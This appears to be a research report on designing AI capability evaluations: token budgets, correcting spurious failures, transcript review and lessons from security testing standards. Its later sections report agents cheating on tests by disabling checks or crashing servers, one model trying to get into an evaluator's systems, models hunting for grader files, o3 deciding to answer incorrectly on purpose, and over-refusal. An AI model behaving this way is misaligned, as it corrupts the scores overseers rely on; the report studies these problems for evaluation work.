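Parallel attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts did better than one long one once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the total budget had to reach at least 23 million tokens before they did better, because an attempt fails if it runs out of tokens before the agent has understood the code. The advantage was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

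The flat-curve rule seems to fail clearly on HealthBench, where longer attempts added almost nothing but separate attempts added 28 points. Some of that gain may come from the grading. A language model marked the answers, and compared with two stronger models, it marked about 17% of them too high by more than 0.2, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not when the evaluator keeps the best of ten attempts. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one answer in ten being marked too high would be about 84% (1 − 0.83^10). The true figure is lower because the errors tended to fall on the same questions, but the 28 points probably still overstate the benefit of separate attempts.

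Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise a success, and repeated answers within one long attempt help more when the model learns which are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. A hacker gets this feedback from the target computer, but a patient with a medical question usually cannot check the answer. The evaluator should give the model the feedback its real user would have.

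### Stopping where success is cheapest

Irregular proposed choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, a measure much like the cost-of-pass in METR's review. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The cost followed this pattern on difficult tasks in the March study.

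Applied to the institute's illustration, the rule gives a surprisingly small budget. If tokens cost $1 per million and every attempt uses its whole budget, the figures are:

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $40 |
| 3 million | 8% | $37 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $57 |
| 50 million | 30% | $167 |

An evaluator who stopped at the cheapest point would use 3 million tokens per attempt and report 8%, even though the model passes the 20% threshold with more compute. This rule suits people who care about efficiency, such as a company that wants to fix as many bugs as possible for its money, or a thief who has thousands of possible victims and does not care which ones he robs.

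It is also hard to interpret without results for individual tasks. For the price of one 50-million-token attempt, an attacker could make sixteen attempts of 3 million tokens. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 74% of the time (1 − 0.92^16). But if the model always solves the same 8% of tasks and only those, sixteen attempts solve no more tasks than one. On a task like The Last Ones, where small budgets produce no successes, evaluators cannot calculate a cost per success, and the rule gives them no reason to try a larger budget.

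### Stopping when the model solves no new tasks

AISI is working on what it calls a "minimum informative budget". The evaluator raises the budget until the model's reach (the hardest tasks it can solve) stops growing. Reach should be less sensitive to luck than the average score if the evaluator follows McFadyen and colleagues in counting a task as within reach only when the model has solved it in at least two separate attempts.

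A model can keep getting more reliable with a larger budget after its reach stops growing. Suppose it solves each of ten tasks in two out of five attempts at 10 million tokens, and in four out of five at 50 million. It solves every task at least once at both budgets, so under the rule evaluators would stop at 10 million. But the larger budget doubles the success rate from 40% to 80%, which would matter a great deal to an attacker who gets only one attempt before the defenders notice.

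The rule also fails when the test has too few hard tasks. METR's review quotes a post in which the institute reports that, without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. A model that has solved every task stops solving new ones only because none are left, so the evaluator needs harder tasks to tell whether the budget is large enough.

An evaluator can't keep using the same budget, because one that was informative for last year's model could be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving with more tokens.

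### Spending what an attacker could spend

Evaluators assessing misuse can base the compute budget on how much money an attacker could spend. METR's 2024 rule is similar in that it ties the budget to the price of human work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* helps explain why tying the budget to that price is better than setting one token limit for every task. Models may use more compute because they are doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because they are spending more on the same job relative to its human price. A fixed limit gives a one-hour task and a 20-hour task the same budget.

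At $100 an hour, an expert would charge $2,000 for the 20 hours that The Last Ones takes, so METR's rule would allow at least $4,000 per attempt. According to McFadyen and colleagues' survey of earlier tests, the institute's budgets for this task went up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $80. A budget that seems large in tokens can therefore be a fiftieth of what METR recommended in 2024, and an attacker could easily afford more.

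Attackers who can hire people have a natural upper limit on how much they would spend on compute. METR's review describes a point at which the next dollar buys more progress from a person than from an agent, and a sensible attacker would stop paying for tokens there. This limit does not apply if the attacker cannot risk taking on an accomplice, or if agents outperform people at every level of spending.

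The evaluator also has to allow for falling prices. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year at the median, or 27-fold under a different calculation that excludes an extreme case. In the institute's illustration, an attacker with $10 per attempt can buy 10 million tokens at $1 per million and succeed 17.5% of the time. If the price falls to $0.20 per million, the same $10 buys 50 million tokens, and the success rate rises to 30%, which is past the threshold. At the slower of the two estimated rates, that fivefold fall would take about six months.

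The attacker's budget is most useful when considered together with the curve. If an evaluator has measured 17.5% at 10 million tokens and the curve is gaining 5.4 points per doubling, stopping there would be indefensible when the threshold is 20%, because another half a doubling would reach it. If the threshold were 60%, a straight line would reach it at about 2.4 billion tokens, or $2,400 per attempt. A criminal group could pay that, but a straight line should not be trusted over another eight doublings. Testing a whole suite of tasks at that budget would cost up to $850,000 for 355 attempts. A few very long attempts at the hardest tasks would cost much less and would still test the part of the curve that matters. The institute now tests frontier models at several budgets, keeps the largest for the hardest tasks, and is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive attempts from cheaper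 ones.

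## Whether to correct failures during the test or keep the test set sealed

A larger token budget doesn't help when an agent refuses the task or the scoring program rejects a correct answer. METR would correct such failures in any attempt, including those that count towards the score. UK AISI and the International Network tell evaluators to tune only on tasks outside the evaluation set.

The two approaches overlap, because METR also uses a separate tuning set and limits what evaluators may correct in the final test. METR tells them to leave "real" failures, such as muddled reasoning about a technical concept, as they are. For what METR calls tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task may do harm on another, evaluators can either correct the failure in the final test or try to fix it on the tuning set and accept whatever remains. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out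 of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

Evaluators can correct a spurious failure by fixing the fault and rerunning the attempt, by patching it and continuing from that point, or by counting the attempt as a success. The choice matters if they have misjudged the failure. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and reviewers mistake 20 genuine failures out of 100 attempts for spurious ones. Counting those 20 as successes would raise the score from 50% to 70%. Rerunning them would raise it to about 60%, because about half of the reruns would fail too.

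### How tuning on the test inflates a score

The argument for keeping the test set sealed is that picking the prompt with the best test score inflates that score, and nobody can see this error by reading transcripts. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true score of 50%, on a test of 100 items. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will by chance be 1.87 standard errors above the true score on average, or about 59% (50 + 1.87 × 5).

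In practice, every prompt is tested on the same 100 items, so the errors are not independent and the scores rise and fall together. Suppose the evaluator draws the items from a large pool in which half are easy and half are hard, and that with any of the prompts the model solves 90% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones. The random selection of items then adds a standard error of 4 points, but it affects all 20 prompts equally. Only the remaining standard error of 3 points varies between prompts, so the best prompt should score about 56% (50 + 1.87 × 3).

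Five attempts at each item would cut that excess from 5.6 points to about 2.5, but would not reduce the 4 points of error from the draw of items. They also would not help if a prompt, such as the reminder about trains after midnight, really does suit particular items.

METR tries to keep correction from turning into tuning by allowing only fixes that would work on nearly any task. If a browsing tool fails to display part of a web page and the repair would need special code for that page, METR counts the failure as the agent's underperformance, even though it looks like a bug. METR also treats a much higher score on the tuning set than on the test set as a sign of overfitting, a check that works only while the test set is untouched. In 2024, METR had not tested whether failures fall into its categories, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

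Reviewers can inflate a score without changing a prompt if they read only the failures. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, but the scoring program rejects five of the correct answers and accepts five incorrect ones. The recorded score is still 50%, which is right. Reviewers who read only the 50 recorded failures will restore the five correct answers and report 55%.

### Faults that a sealed test would preserve

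Some of the best evidence against trusting an unexamined score comes from UK AISI. Its researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. UK AISI identified the models only by developer, labelled A or B. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts to identify problems, then estimated how common those problems were using message counts, keyword searches and another language model.

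Model B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically submitted its refusal as an answer, was told the answer was wrong and refused again, for about 800 messages. It called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A refusal appeared in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage policy warning in 31%. Models B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold expected a call in every one. Some models gave up partway and asked the user for help, although no user was present. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high".

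UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. The institute did not repair the faults and rerun the tests, so the study doesn't show how much the faults lowered the scores.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They examined results from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. The score was the share of tasks that a model would complete five times out of five. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the grading was right, and the researchers checked each case themselves.

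Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding all 25 raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

An evaluator who refused to look at the results would have reported about half the score that the models achieved on the sound tasks. However, the models might not reach 40% on repaired versions of the other 25 tasks, which could also be harder. The search for faults began with tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to find faults that made a task too easy.

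Most of these are faults in the test rather than the agent. Evaluators can repair them without tuning the agent, provided that they apply each repair to every model and to successes as well as failures. They can also read the results and still keep the test set sealed, as long as they don't use the results to tune the agent. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

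METR counts refusals as spurious failures even though they come from the model, so they don't fit this division well. A version of the model that doesn't refuse may behave differently on every task, so the evaluator should rerun the whole test, not just the refused attempts.

### Reading transcripts at scale

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search them. UK AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 failed attempts for one kind of statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts once would cost about £2,100, or somewhat less because successful attempts tended to be shorter.

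*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a detailed method for analyzing test logs. Staff from METR, UK AISI and CAISI helped write it, so people on both sides of the disagreement about test sets agree on much of how to read the results. In one example, after an unexpectedly low score on Cybench, the team looked for refusals by searching the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". Models refused in too many different ways for this to work, so the team had a language model sort the attempts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

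They reported 99% agreement with human labels on 400 samples. After studying the results, they refined one category to include agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, then checked the new version against the same samples. Reusing samples this way is the error that a sealed test set is supposed to prevent, and here it affected the tool for checking the test. It probably did little harm because agreement was already so high, but Kirgis and colleagues advise keeping a separate set of human labels for the final check.

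Long runs make the problem worse. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a transcript-reading tool on an AI research test that generated almost 13 million tokens. They warned that language model assistants give evaluators many choices about how to classify behaviour, which could make the analysis harder to reproduce. An evaluator could try several definitions of a spurious failure and keep the one that gave a convenient score, much like choosing the best of 20 prompts.

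### Successes that come from cheating

Agents can also pass a task without the skill it is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its old transcripts for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the test implements it. This counts as cheating whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

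As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, three language models reviewed each transcript and gave a confidence from 1 to 10 for each type of cheating. CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful one. Since the reviewers may have missed some, the rates are lower bounds:

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
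|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

On CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known software vulnerability. In one case CAISI describes, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding. Several models found shortcuts on the same few tasks, so the 4.8% reflects weaknesses in those tasks as well as the models' behaviour.

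Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess at least one answer, and none of the guesses worked. In UK AISI's 2026 analysis, all five models tried to cheat on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating rate. Earlier research cited in CAISI's *Background* found that more capable models generally cheated more, but on tasks that researchers had deliberately made impossible.

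One of UK AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A reviewer would have to excuse the failure, since nobody could have solved the task, but still record the cheating. Reviewers can't rely on the model's own account. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

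Even when evaluators detect the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting attempts that used shortcuts as failures will underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks without them. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for shortcuts that may not exist outside the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

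In 2024, METR worried about developers who wanted low scores, so if the score fell significantly after evaluators removed or reran attempts, METR treated the drop as evidence of gaming. But an honest review can also lower the score dramatically when a model cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rule against downward corrections would then leave a meaningless result.

Evaluators can avoid some of these decisions by making cheating harder. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes moving coding tests offline and limiting cyber agents to package downloads and approved websites. These limits could also lower honest scores, because they withhold internet access that a real attacker would have. CAISI also found that one of its old rules was too strict. It had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any further information about a vulnerability. Human researchers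 would often download the source code and inspect it, and the new rule allows agents to do the same.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which can distort a score in either direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that search for grading files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader wants. The rate of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

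Those experiments measured what models choose to do, not how far test awareness lowers capability scores. But a model that recognises a capability test could sandbag. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score in physics would bring a penalty, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

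Neither correction nor a sealed test set deals well with a model that fails deliberately when it recognises a test. Separate tasks don't help if the model recognises both sets as tests, and reviewers may not realise that its mistakes are deliberate. Evaluators can at least remove obvious clues that the model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages displayed a folder called "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. Removing such a clue could affect every attempt, so correcting a few failures by hand would not be enough.

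### What the compromises cost

Evaluators can report both an uncorrected and a corrected score. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the reviewers' judgement, and a very wide gap is a sign that the test is unreliable. The corrected score has to account for successes that the reviewers reject, so they have to read the transcripts of successful attempts too. In the earlier example of 200 attempts, that would raise the reading time from 40 hours to about 67.

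If a danger threshold lies between the two scores, evaluators still have to decide which score to use. A developer worried about theft of the model should use the corrected score. A company buying the model as it stands should count refusals as failures, since its staff will encounter them too, but should still correct grading errors.

Having two people classify the failures independently makes the corrected score more trustworthy but doubles the labour. Suppose a model succeeds in 100 of 200 attempts, and each reviewer calls 25 of the 100 failures spurious, with 20 in common. If spurious failures count as successes, the score is 60% using only the 20 they agree on and 65% using all 30 that at least one of them picked. The reviewers gave the same label to 90 of the 100 failures, but they would have agreed on about 62 or 63 if each had labelled a quarter of them spurious at random.

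Dubois and colleagues recommend that reviewers not know what result the researcher expects. Hiding the model's identity is harder, because reviewers can recognise a model's habits. One model in UK AISI's study addressed its user as "My dearest friend", which a reviewer who had seen it once would recognise. Hiding the score may make the reviewing worse. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the score from their language model judges, but CAISI supplied it because its judges struggled to tell whether an attempt had succeeded.

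Evaluators can also write the rules for correction before the final test, using the failures they found on the tuning set. Under METR's criteria, which are a reasonable start, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the failure, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. Fixed rules prevent reviewers from inventing an excuse after seeing a disappointing score, but they will miss new kinds of failure. A rule that covered only refusals in a model's ordinary messages could have missed most of B4's refusals, which were in its submitted answers. Evaluators can report new kinds of failure separately without correcting the main score for them, but that score will then be too low.

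The cleanest solution is to repair everything and then run the agent on a fresh test set. In the example with 20 prompts, the winning prompt would average 50% on 100 new items, which would remove the nine-point overestimate. New items are hard to find, particularly long tasks that take specialists days to write and check. An evaluator could hold some back from the start, but each set would then give a less precise score. It makes sense to save the second set for changes to the agent, because a repaired scoring program can regrade the old answers without any new tasks.

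## What security testing standards offer for specifying effort

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before a criminal finds them. If the testers find nothing in two days, the system may be secure, or they may have lacked skill, time or luck. An AI model's low score is ambiguous in much the same way. Standards bodies have tried several ways to make a test that finds nothing more informative. Some specify the procedure or how often to test, others specify the testers' experience and a minimum duration, and one rates how strong an attacker a product can withstand.

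### Procedure, scope and frequency

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers agree the rules with the system's owner, map the system and compare it with databases of known weaknesses, then try to exploit what they find. They often learn something new from a successful attack and return to the discovery phase. If they can't exploit one weakness, they try another.

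A test of this kind can show the "likely level of sophistication an attacker needs" to break in, which is close to what AI evaluators want to know about misuse. But the four phases don't specify how many hours or failed attacks are enough. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which security professionals wrote, also divides the work into stages, from the first talks with the client to the final report. Testers could complete every stage in two days or two months, just as a team could rush through UK AISI's checklist.

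Companies that handle card payments follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which fixes the scope and frequency of tests. Version 4.0.1, as reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, requires a company to test its defences from inside its network "at least once every 12 months" and after any significant upgrade or change. The tester may be an employee but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The same rule applies to tests from outside the network (WithPCI, *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*).

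According to Cloudaware's *A penetration testing methodology is defined, documented, and implemented by the entity*, penetration tests must cover the whole perimeter of systems that hold card data, and the company must consider threats and weaknesses from the past 12 months. Some service providers test more often than other companies. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*, they must test the barriers that separate card data from other networks at least every six months.

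A company could meet all these requirements with a fairly shallow test. The rule about retesting after a significant change would transfer best to AI, where such a change might be a new scaffold, a new tool or another round of training. Yearly testing alone would be too infrequent, given how quickly UK AISI has found models improving at cyber tasks.

### Experienced testers and twelve weeks of attacks

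Other schemes specify who does the testing. CREST, an industry body, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme relies on accredited companies to attack British financial firms as criminals or states might.

The European Union has put similar requirements into law for large banks, stock exchanges, insurers and other important financial firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), an external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two other testers with two years each. Together, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. A firm may hire less experienced testers only in exceptional circumstances, and must then take and record steps to reduce the risks.

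An equivalent rule for elicitation would be useful because results depend so much on the evaluator's skill. It could require someone on the team to have elicited the same kind of capability from several earlier models. It could not require five years' experience, since few people had built agents from language models before 2023.

The EU tests follow an earlier European framework, TIBER-EU. Before the attack, a separate team typically spends about four weeks studying who might target the firm and how. The testers then attack the firm's live systems without its defenders' knowledge, trying to reach agreed objectives called flags. Based on experience with TIBER-EU, the European Commission decided that the attack phase "should be at least 12 weeks". Firms on the list go through the process at least every three years, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing,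 in full*.

METR, by comparison, had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, a sixth of the EU's minimum. The jobs differ because a bank's attackers have to get past its defences unnoticed, while an evaluator starts with access to the model. Even so, European regulators thought experienced professionals needed three months for a realistic attack on one company.

The EU rules also let the small team managing the test for the firm give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network, if the supervising authority agrees. This partly makes up for the extra time and resources a real attacker might have. If an AI agent stops at step 17 of a 32-step attack, evaluators could similarly supply the password it failed to find and see how many of the remaining steps it completes, as long as they report the assisted result separately.

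Another option is to fix the evaluator's effort in advance. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, with defined skill levels for evaluators and estimated units of work for each task. METR's month of elicitation was similar. A fixed period makes the cost predictable and the results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker would stop at the same point.

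### How Common Criteria evaluators rate an attack

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and network equipment. Its evaluators rate the effort an attack requires, which they call attack potential. Common Criteria's *Publications* lists the 2022 edition of the method for current evaluations, and ISO (2026) published a new edition of the corresponding international standard in May. These are the points in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022):

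| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
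| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Evaluators add the five numbers. An attack that scores 0–9 needs Basic attack potential, 10–13 needs Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate and 20–24 High. A score of 25 or more is beyond High. A product can claim one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, and the highest means it withstands attackers with High potential. If evaluators find a 21-point attack that works, the product fails at the highest level, however many other attacks it has resisted.

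The methodology gives the example of a terminal that asks for a pass number. Users choose four to six digits, without repeating a digit or using a run such as 3456. In the worst case they choose four, which leaves 5,026 possibilities (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, less 14 runs). The terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this with no special equipment or knowledge, and the methodology gives the attack one point because it takes more than a day. The example also assumes "easy" access, which should add another point, but either total is far below the 10 points needed to leave the lowest band.

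Common Criteria evaluators add the factors because attackers can partly substitute one for another. An expert with a good tool may do in a day what would take a less skilled person a month. Elicitation methods can also substitute for one another, since evaluators might reach a given score with a clever scaffold, a larger token budget or fine-tuning.

### An elicitation exercise in points

Suppose evaluators want to know how much effort it takes to make a closed model complete a simulated network attack in at least 20% of attempts. Ordinary prompts fail, but an expert programmer spends five weeks building a scaffold that works. Here the points measure the effort needed to elicit the capability, so a low total means many people could elicit it.

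The total depends on how the programmer gets access to the model. Under the Common Criteria definitions, an attacker who needs a month or more on an account that the developer monitors has a "difficult" window of opportunity. But the programmer might build the scaffold on an open-weight model and, if it also works on the closed one, need less than a day on the closed model. Once the programmer publishes the scaffold, a proficient stranger could run it the same day. A team with one expert in machine learning and another in hacking might spend two weeks fine-tuning an open-weight model to pass the same test.

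| Factor | Scaffold built on the monitored account | Scaffold built on another model | Published scaffold | Fine-tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 27 (beyond High) | 18 (Moderate) | 4 (Basic) | 14 (Moderate) |

Evaluators use the easiest route that works, so the closed model's rating falls from 18 to 4 when the programmer publishes the scaffold, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

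Car security has the same problem. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the first person to attack a type of component may need weeks or months, while someone repeating the attack needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. In the paper's example scale, changes in public knowledge can move the points for time and expertise by up to 16. The bands for high, medium and low ratings are 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so one publication can move an attack from one end of the scale to the other.

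Some hardware evaluators therefore score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. For smartcards, discovering an attack earns up to 6 points for time and repeating it earns up to 10, according to slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026). ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* explains that evaluators then add the two scores because a complete attack requires both parts. For elicitation, it would be better to report the effort of building the scaffold separately from the effort of using it, because a second attacker only has to use it.

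### Which factors to keep

Time, expertise and knowledge of the target carry over well to elicitation, though each needs adjustment. Ten proficient programmers who work for a month get the same 7 points as one who works alone, so an elicitation scale should count working hours as well as elapsed time. It should also distinguish skill with language models from knowledge of the subject, because a biologist may be very bad at building scaffolds. Knowledge of the target could cover prompts and techniques that only the developer's staff know.

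The window of opportunity still matters when a developer watches for misuse and closes suspicious accounts, but much less for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers for as long as they like.

Equipment is the factor that fits worst, because computing power that anyone can rent would usually count as standard equipment. In UK AISI's illustration, raising the token budget from 2 million to 50 million made a large difference. Yet both budgets would get zero points for equipment, because even the larger one costs only $50 at $1 per million tokens. Compute needs its own factor, measured in money or tokens. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring attacks on machine learning models, already combines computational resources with the attacker's time and number of steps.

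An elicitation scale also needs a factor for access, which can range from ordinary queries to possession of the weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that red teams be able to make any reasonably foreseeable improvement. It stresses tools for cyber tests and fine-tuning for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The closest factor to access in the points table is knowledge of the target. Rating closely guarded weights as "critical" knowledge would raise the fine-tuning route from 14 points to 25, but having the weights is different from knowing how the model works.

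| Common Criteria factor | Version for elicitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Keep, and add working hours |
| Expertise | Keep, with separate ratings for skill with models and subject knowledge |
| Knowledge of the target | Keep, for techniques that are not public |
| Window of opportunity | Keep for monitored accounts, and add the number of attempts allowed |
| Equipment | Replace with compute per attempt and in total |
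| No equivalent | Add access: queries, fine-tuning service or weights |
| No equivalent | Add the success rate that counts as a pass |

The last row is necessary because Common Criteria evaluators classify each attack as a success or a failure, while a model may succeed one time in ten. A scaffold that reaches a 20% success rate and one that reaches 80% should not get the same rating just because they took the same effort to build.

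The points themselves are harder to borrow. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators are expected to adjust them for particular technologies. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied other established scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores barely varied between types of attack. Those systems work differently from the Common Criteria table, but the result is a good reason to test any borrowed scale before using it.

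Researchers could do this by having several teams use the same number of points in different ways on one model. If a 14-point scaffold reached 20% and 14 points of fine-tuning reached 70%, the points would need changing. Until someone runs these experiments, evaluators could rate each factor and leave out the total. Common Criteria already allows this when a product's developer describes the attackers it expects.

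### What a failed attack can establish

The obvious objection is that testing can prove a system has a weakness but can't prove it is secure, however many attacks fail. Elicitation has the same problem, since a low score may only mean that nobody tried the right scaffold.

Certifiers deal with this by making a narrower claim. FMV, the Swedish certification body, explains in *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that an evaluation at the second of the five levels gives assurance against attackers with Basic potential and does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A pass therefore means evaluators found no attack within the means of a particular kind of attacker. AI evaluators could make the same kind of claim, for example that one expert with a month, $50 per attempt and no fine-tuning could not bring the model to 20%.

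One failed scaffold is not enough to support even that claim. In the exercise, fine-tuning an open-weight model took fewer points than building a scaffold. An evaluator who used 18 points on a scaffold for that model and failed would have missed an easier route. Common Criteria evaluators list the possible attacks first, rate each one on paper and then test where necessary. An elicitation team could list prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and fine-tuning in the same way. Scarfone and colleagues similarly advise combining techniques, because no single one gives a comprehensive picture.

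Using several teams also helps. If a working scaffold exists and each team has a 30% chance of finding it, one team will miss it 70% of the time, while five independent teams will all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7^5). Real teams tend to read the same papers and try the same ideas, so the chance that all five miss it will be higher.

### Slow standards and fast models

Another objection is that models change much faster than standards. CERT-EU reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that the most powerful AI systems now match or exceed human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. The Common Criteria table gives 6 points for an expert and 10 for three months' work. If an AI agent lets a proficient person do the same job in a week, those 16 points fall to 4. AI is therefore making the scale less reliable even for the ordinary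 products it was meant for.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that governments and standards bodies should keep requirements for AI evaluations fairly general. Companies know much more about elicitation than officials do, so it is difficult for officials to specify the method. That gap is smaller now that UK AISI and CAISI have tested many models themselves, but a detailed list of required techniques would still go out of date within months.

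Security standards partly avoid this by putting the details somewhere easier to change. Common Criteria has separate supporting documents on how to apply its method to particular technologies. Under the EU rules, the firm gets new information about likely attackers before every test, so the regulation doesn't have to name them. An AI standard could likewise require evaluators to match the best public scaffolds at the time of the test, and list those scaffolds in a separate document updated every few months.

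Common Criteria also has a sensible rule for products built from already evaluated parts. Evaluators look for weaknesses that have become public since the earlier evaluation. They needn't reopen older weaknesses unless something, such as new technology, has significantly reduced the attack potential required to exploit them. For AI, a much better public scaffold or a sharp fall in token prices could be a reason to re-evaluate an unchanged model.

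### Minimal compliance

Checklists can also encourage people to do the least that will pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' safety policies on many criteria, including whether the developer had justified its elicitation as thorough enough to match what threat actors might do. One policy got 50% on this criterion, although it gave no evidence that the evaluations were comprehensive and did not refer to any estimate of attackers' efforts. It listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools, which any developer could do before starting work.

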